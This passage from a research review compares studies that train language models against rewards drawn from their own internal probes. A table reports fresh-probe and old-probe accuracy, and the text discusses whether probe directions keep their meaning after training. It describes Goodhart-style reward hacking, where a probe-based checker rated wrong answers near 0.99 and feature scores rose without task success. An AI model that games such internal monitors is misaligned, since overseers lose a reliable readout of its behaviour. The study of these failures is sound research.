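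Comparison with the Gemma study is difficult. Prasad and colleagues always took their rewards from the original model's activations, whereas Yeung and Ramaswamy took theirs from a copy that they updated to the latest version of the model in each round, so changes in the model's representations could feed back into the reward. That may explain why one training run went well and the other badly, but the studies also differ in model size, task and the other terms in the reward.

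*When Internal Feedback Goodharts* describes a small experiment in which researchers used a robot-control model's internal features to choose among possible actions, without training the model. The chosen actions had much higher feature scores than randomly chosen ones, but the robot succeeded in only one of four trials, the same as with random choice. The model's history and internal connections had not changed, so a gap between a readout and the result people wanted does not prove that the readout's meaning has changed.

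### The missing tests of role

The table lists what each study measured after training. The row for Wehner and Fritz covers preference training with one probe, and the row for Libon and colleagues covers the Llama model with a continuously refitted linear probe.

| Study | Fresh probe | Old probe | Steering or ablation of the probed direction | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prasad and colleagues | Not reported | Flagging probe caught 61% of unsupported claims (62% before) | None | 10% fewer unsupported claims from the model alone |
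| Wehner and Fritz | AUC 0.926 | AUC 0.977 if used in training, 0.938 if not | None | Toxic replies fell from 23% to 14% |
| Libon and colleagues | AUC 0.90 | Not reported | None | Harmfulness fell from 0.76 to 0.22 |
| Yeung and Ramaswamy | Not reported | Estimates near 0.99 even for wrong answers | Before and after, for accuracy only | Checker's score fell from 0.57 to 0.32 |

The experiments provide the most evidence about the correlational account, although the Llama study omits the most important comparison for it, the original probe's AUC on the trained model. The descriptions of the training are relevant to the history account, but there is almost no evidence about the role account. Libon and colleagues removed the directions associated with refusal from their trained models, which hardly changed the harmfulness of the continuously refitted ones. The same operation raised the standard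 Llama model's score from 0.09 to 0.76. This suggests that the new behaviour doesn't depend on the usual refusal mechanism, but it doesn't show whether the behaviour depends on the harm direction.

The missing test is feasible, because researchers have already run a version of it for ordinary fine-tuning. In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) compared Llama-3.1-8B with a version fine-tuned into a reasoning model. The reasoning model often backtracks, stopping partway through a problem to try another approach. They found a direction in the original model's activations that caused backtracking when they added it to the reasoning model's activations. Adding it to the original model's activations didn't cause backtracking at any strength they tried.

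When Ward and colleagues calculated the direction from the reasoning model's activations instead, its cosine with the first direction was about 0.74, so the two models seem to share much the same vehicle. Its effect on later computation, however, was different. The direction was also a poor detector of backtracking. This is nearly the reverse of the correctness direction in the arithmetic model, which predicted success well but didn't produce it. Ward and colleagues studied only one reasoning model, and they think the direction is one of several that contribute to backtracking. They suggest that it may represent a more abstract concept that the two models use differently. On the correlational account, that concept could be the direction's content in both models, whereas on the role account, the further training may have changed what the direction means even though the direction itself changed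 little.
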